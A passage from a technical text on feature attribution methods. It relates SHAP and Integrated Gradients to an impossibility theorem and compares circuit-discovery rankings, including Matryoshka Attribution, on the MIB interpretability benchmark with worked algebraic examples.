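Theorem 6 is consistent with the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, because it uses the scores at every combination of feature values, while their theorem concerns the scores at one input. The full set of scores determines both whether a feature matters and how the model responds when the feature changes, so it is enough to answer the recourse question. Suppose that two models give feature j the same score at every point of the extended support. Because SHAP is linear in the model, feature j then scores zero everywhere in the difference between the two models, so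 by Theorem 6 that difference does not depend on feature j. Both models therefore respond in the same way when feature j changes.

The earlier example f = x₁·(4x₂ − 3), with baseline (0, 0), shows how. When x₁ rose from 1 to 2 with x₂ = 1, the output rose by 1 but the score of x₁ fell from −1 to −2. The scores at x₂ = 0, which are −3 and −6, supply the missing information. With two features and a single baseline input of zeros, the effect of moving x₁ from 0 to its present value is

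f(x₁, x₂) − f(0, x₂) = 2·φ₁(x₁, x₂) − φ₁(x₁, 0)

This gives 2·(−1) + 3 = 1 for x₁ = 1 and 2·(−2) + 6 = 2 for x₁ = 2, so the output rises by 1, as it should. But anyone who can compute all these scores can also compare the two outputs directly. Continuous features also have infinitely many combinations, so a finite sample supports only statements about averages.

### Scores trained for a task

A user can choose scores that perform well on the task they care about instead of seeking a guarantee. For example, researchers who study language models want to find the circuit behind a behaviour, meaning a small set of internal components that is enough to produce it. Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) introduced *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares methods for this task. They found that attribution methods and methods that learn a mask over the components did best.

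Each test uses two prompts with different correct answers, such as two sentences that differ in a name. A method ranks the model's components. The benchmark runs the model on the first prompt but replaces the values of all except the top-ranked components with their values on the second prompt. It measures how strongly the model still prefers the first answer to the second, on a scale where 0 is the result of replacing every component and 1 is the result of replacing none. The main score is the area under the curve that plots this measure against the share of components kept, from almost none to all.

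Arora and colleagues compared Matryoshka Attribution with other methods on 12 combinations of task and model. The table gives average results on the validation data for single components, such as attention heads, and for the connections between them. The simple gradient here is the gradient times the difference between the two prompts' values. A random ordering scores about 0.25, because the model's preference for the right answer typically stays near 0 until half of the components are in place and then rises to 1. Compactness, a second measure, counts only whether the model still prefers the right answer and gives more weight to small circuits.

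| Ordering | Area, components | Area, connections | Compactness, components | Compactness, connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | about 0.25 | about 0.25 | not given | not given |
| Simple gradient | 0.46 | not given | 0.15 | not given |
| IG, 10 steps | 1.30 | 1.61 | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 2.06 | 6.59 | 0.48 | 0.83 |

The simple gradient was close to random on 7 of the 12 combinations, with scores between 0.25 and 0.32. IG did far better, but only with enough steps along the path between the two prompts. With 5 steps instead of 10, its average for components fell to 0.82. For components, Matryoshka Attribution beat both the simple gradient and IG on all 12 combinations in the test data. It needed 500 backward passes, fewer than IG with 10 steps.

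The size of its lead depends on the measure. An area of 6.59 means the partly replaced model, on average, favours the right answer more than six times as strongly as the full model does. This can happen when the ranking leaves out connections that work against the right answer. Such a circuit exaggerates the model's behaviour instead of reproducing it. On compactness, IG did better for connections and almost as well for components. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses another of the benchmark's measures, which scores how closely a circuit matches the full model, with 0 being a perfect match. A random ordering scores about 0.74 on it for Llama 3.1, and a circuit that exaggerates the behaviour sixfold would do worse.

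Training on the task nevertheless seems to help. Without its learning step, Matryoshka Attribution averaged 1.33 for components, about the same as IG, which fits the proof that its first update is a form of IG. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods also worked well on this benchmark, as did filtering out components whose contributions were unstable.

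### When the task is a swap with the baseline

IG's success on this benchmark is compatible with the impossibility theorem because the benchmark depends on the level of a model's output at two points, not on its slope. The benchmark replaces a component's value on one prompt with its value on the other, and IG uses these same two values as its input and baseline. In an additive model, a component's IG score is exactly the change in output that this replacement causes, so ranking by IG gives the best circuit of every size. Models A and B have opposite slopes but the same score of +2, and both outputs fall by 2 when t moves from 0 to the baseline of 3, so the score is correct for this task.

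When components interact, IG is no longer exact, but completeness can still help. Suppose that two components back each other up and a third has a small effect of its own:

f = x₁ + x₂ − x₁·x₂ + 0.1·x₃

x₁, x₂ and x₃ all equal 1 on the first prompt and 0 on the second, so the full output is 1.1. Replacing either x₁ or x₂ alone doesn't change the output, because the other compensates, and both have a gradient of zero. One-at-a-time replacement and the simple gradient therefore rank x₃ first, even though a circuit with only x₃ outputs 0.1 and one with only x₁ outputs 1. IG's attributions must sum to 1.1, and it gives ½ each to x₁ and x₂ and 0.1 to x₃.

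Backups of this kind may explain why measuring effects directly, by replacing one component at a time, does not score highest on this benchmark. On the test data, this method beat a random ordering by 0.87, compared with 1.02 for IG with 10 steps and 1.79 for Matryoshka Attribution. It also required at least 63,000 model runs per task. As with min(x₁, x₂), measuring each effect separately does not show what happens when many components change together.

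The example also shows where training can improve on IG. For a circuit of two components, the IG ranking keeps x₁ and x₂, which gives an output of 1. Keeping x₁ and x₃ gives 1.1, because x₂ adds nothing when x₁ is already included. Training that optimises the performance of whole sets can find this better pair, but is not guaranteed to.
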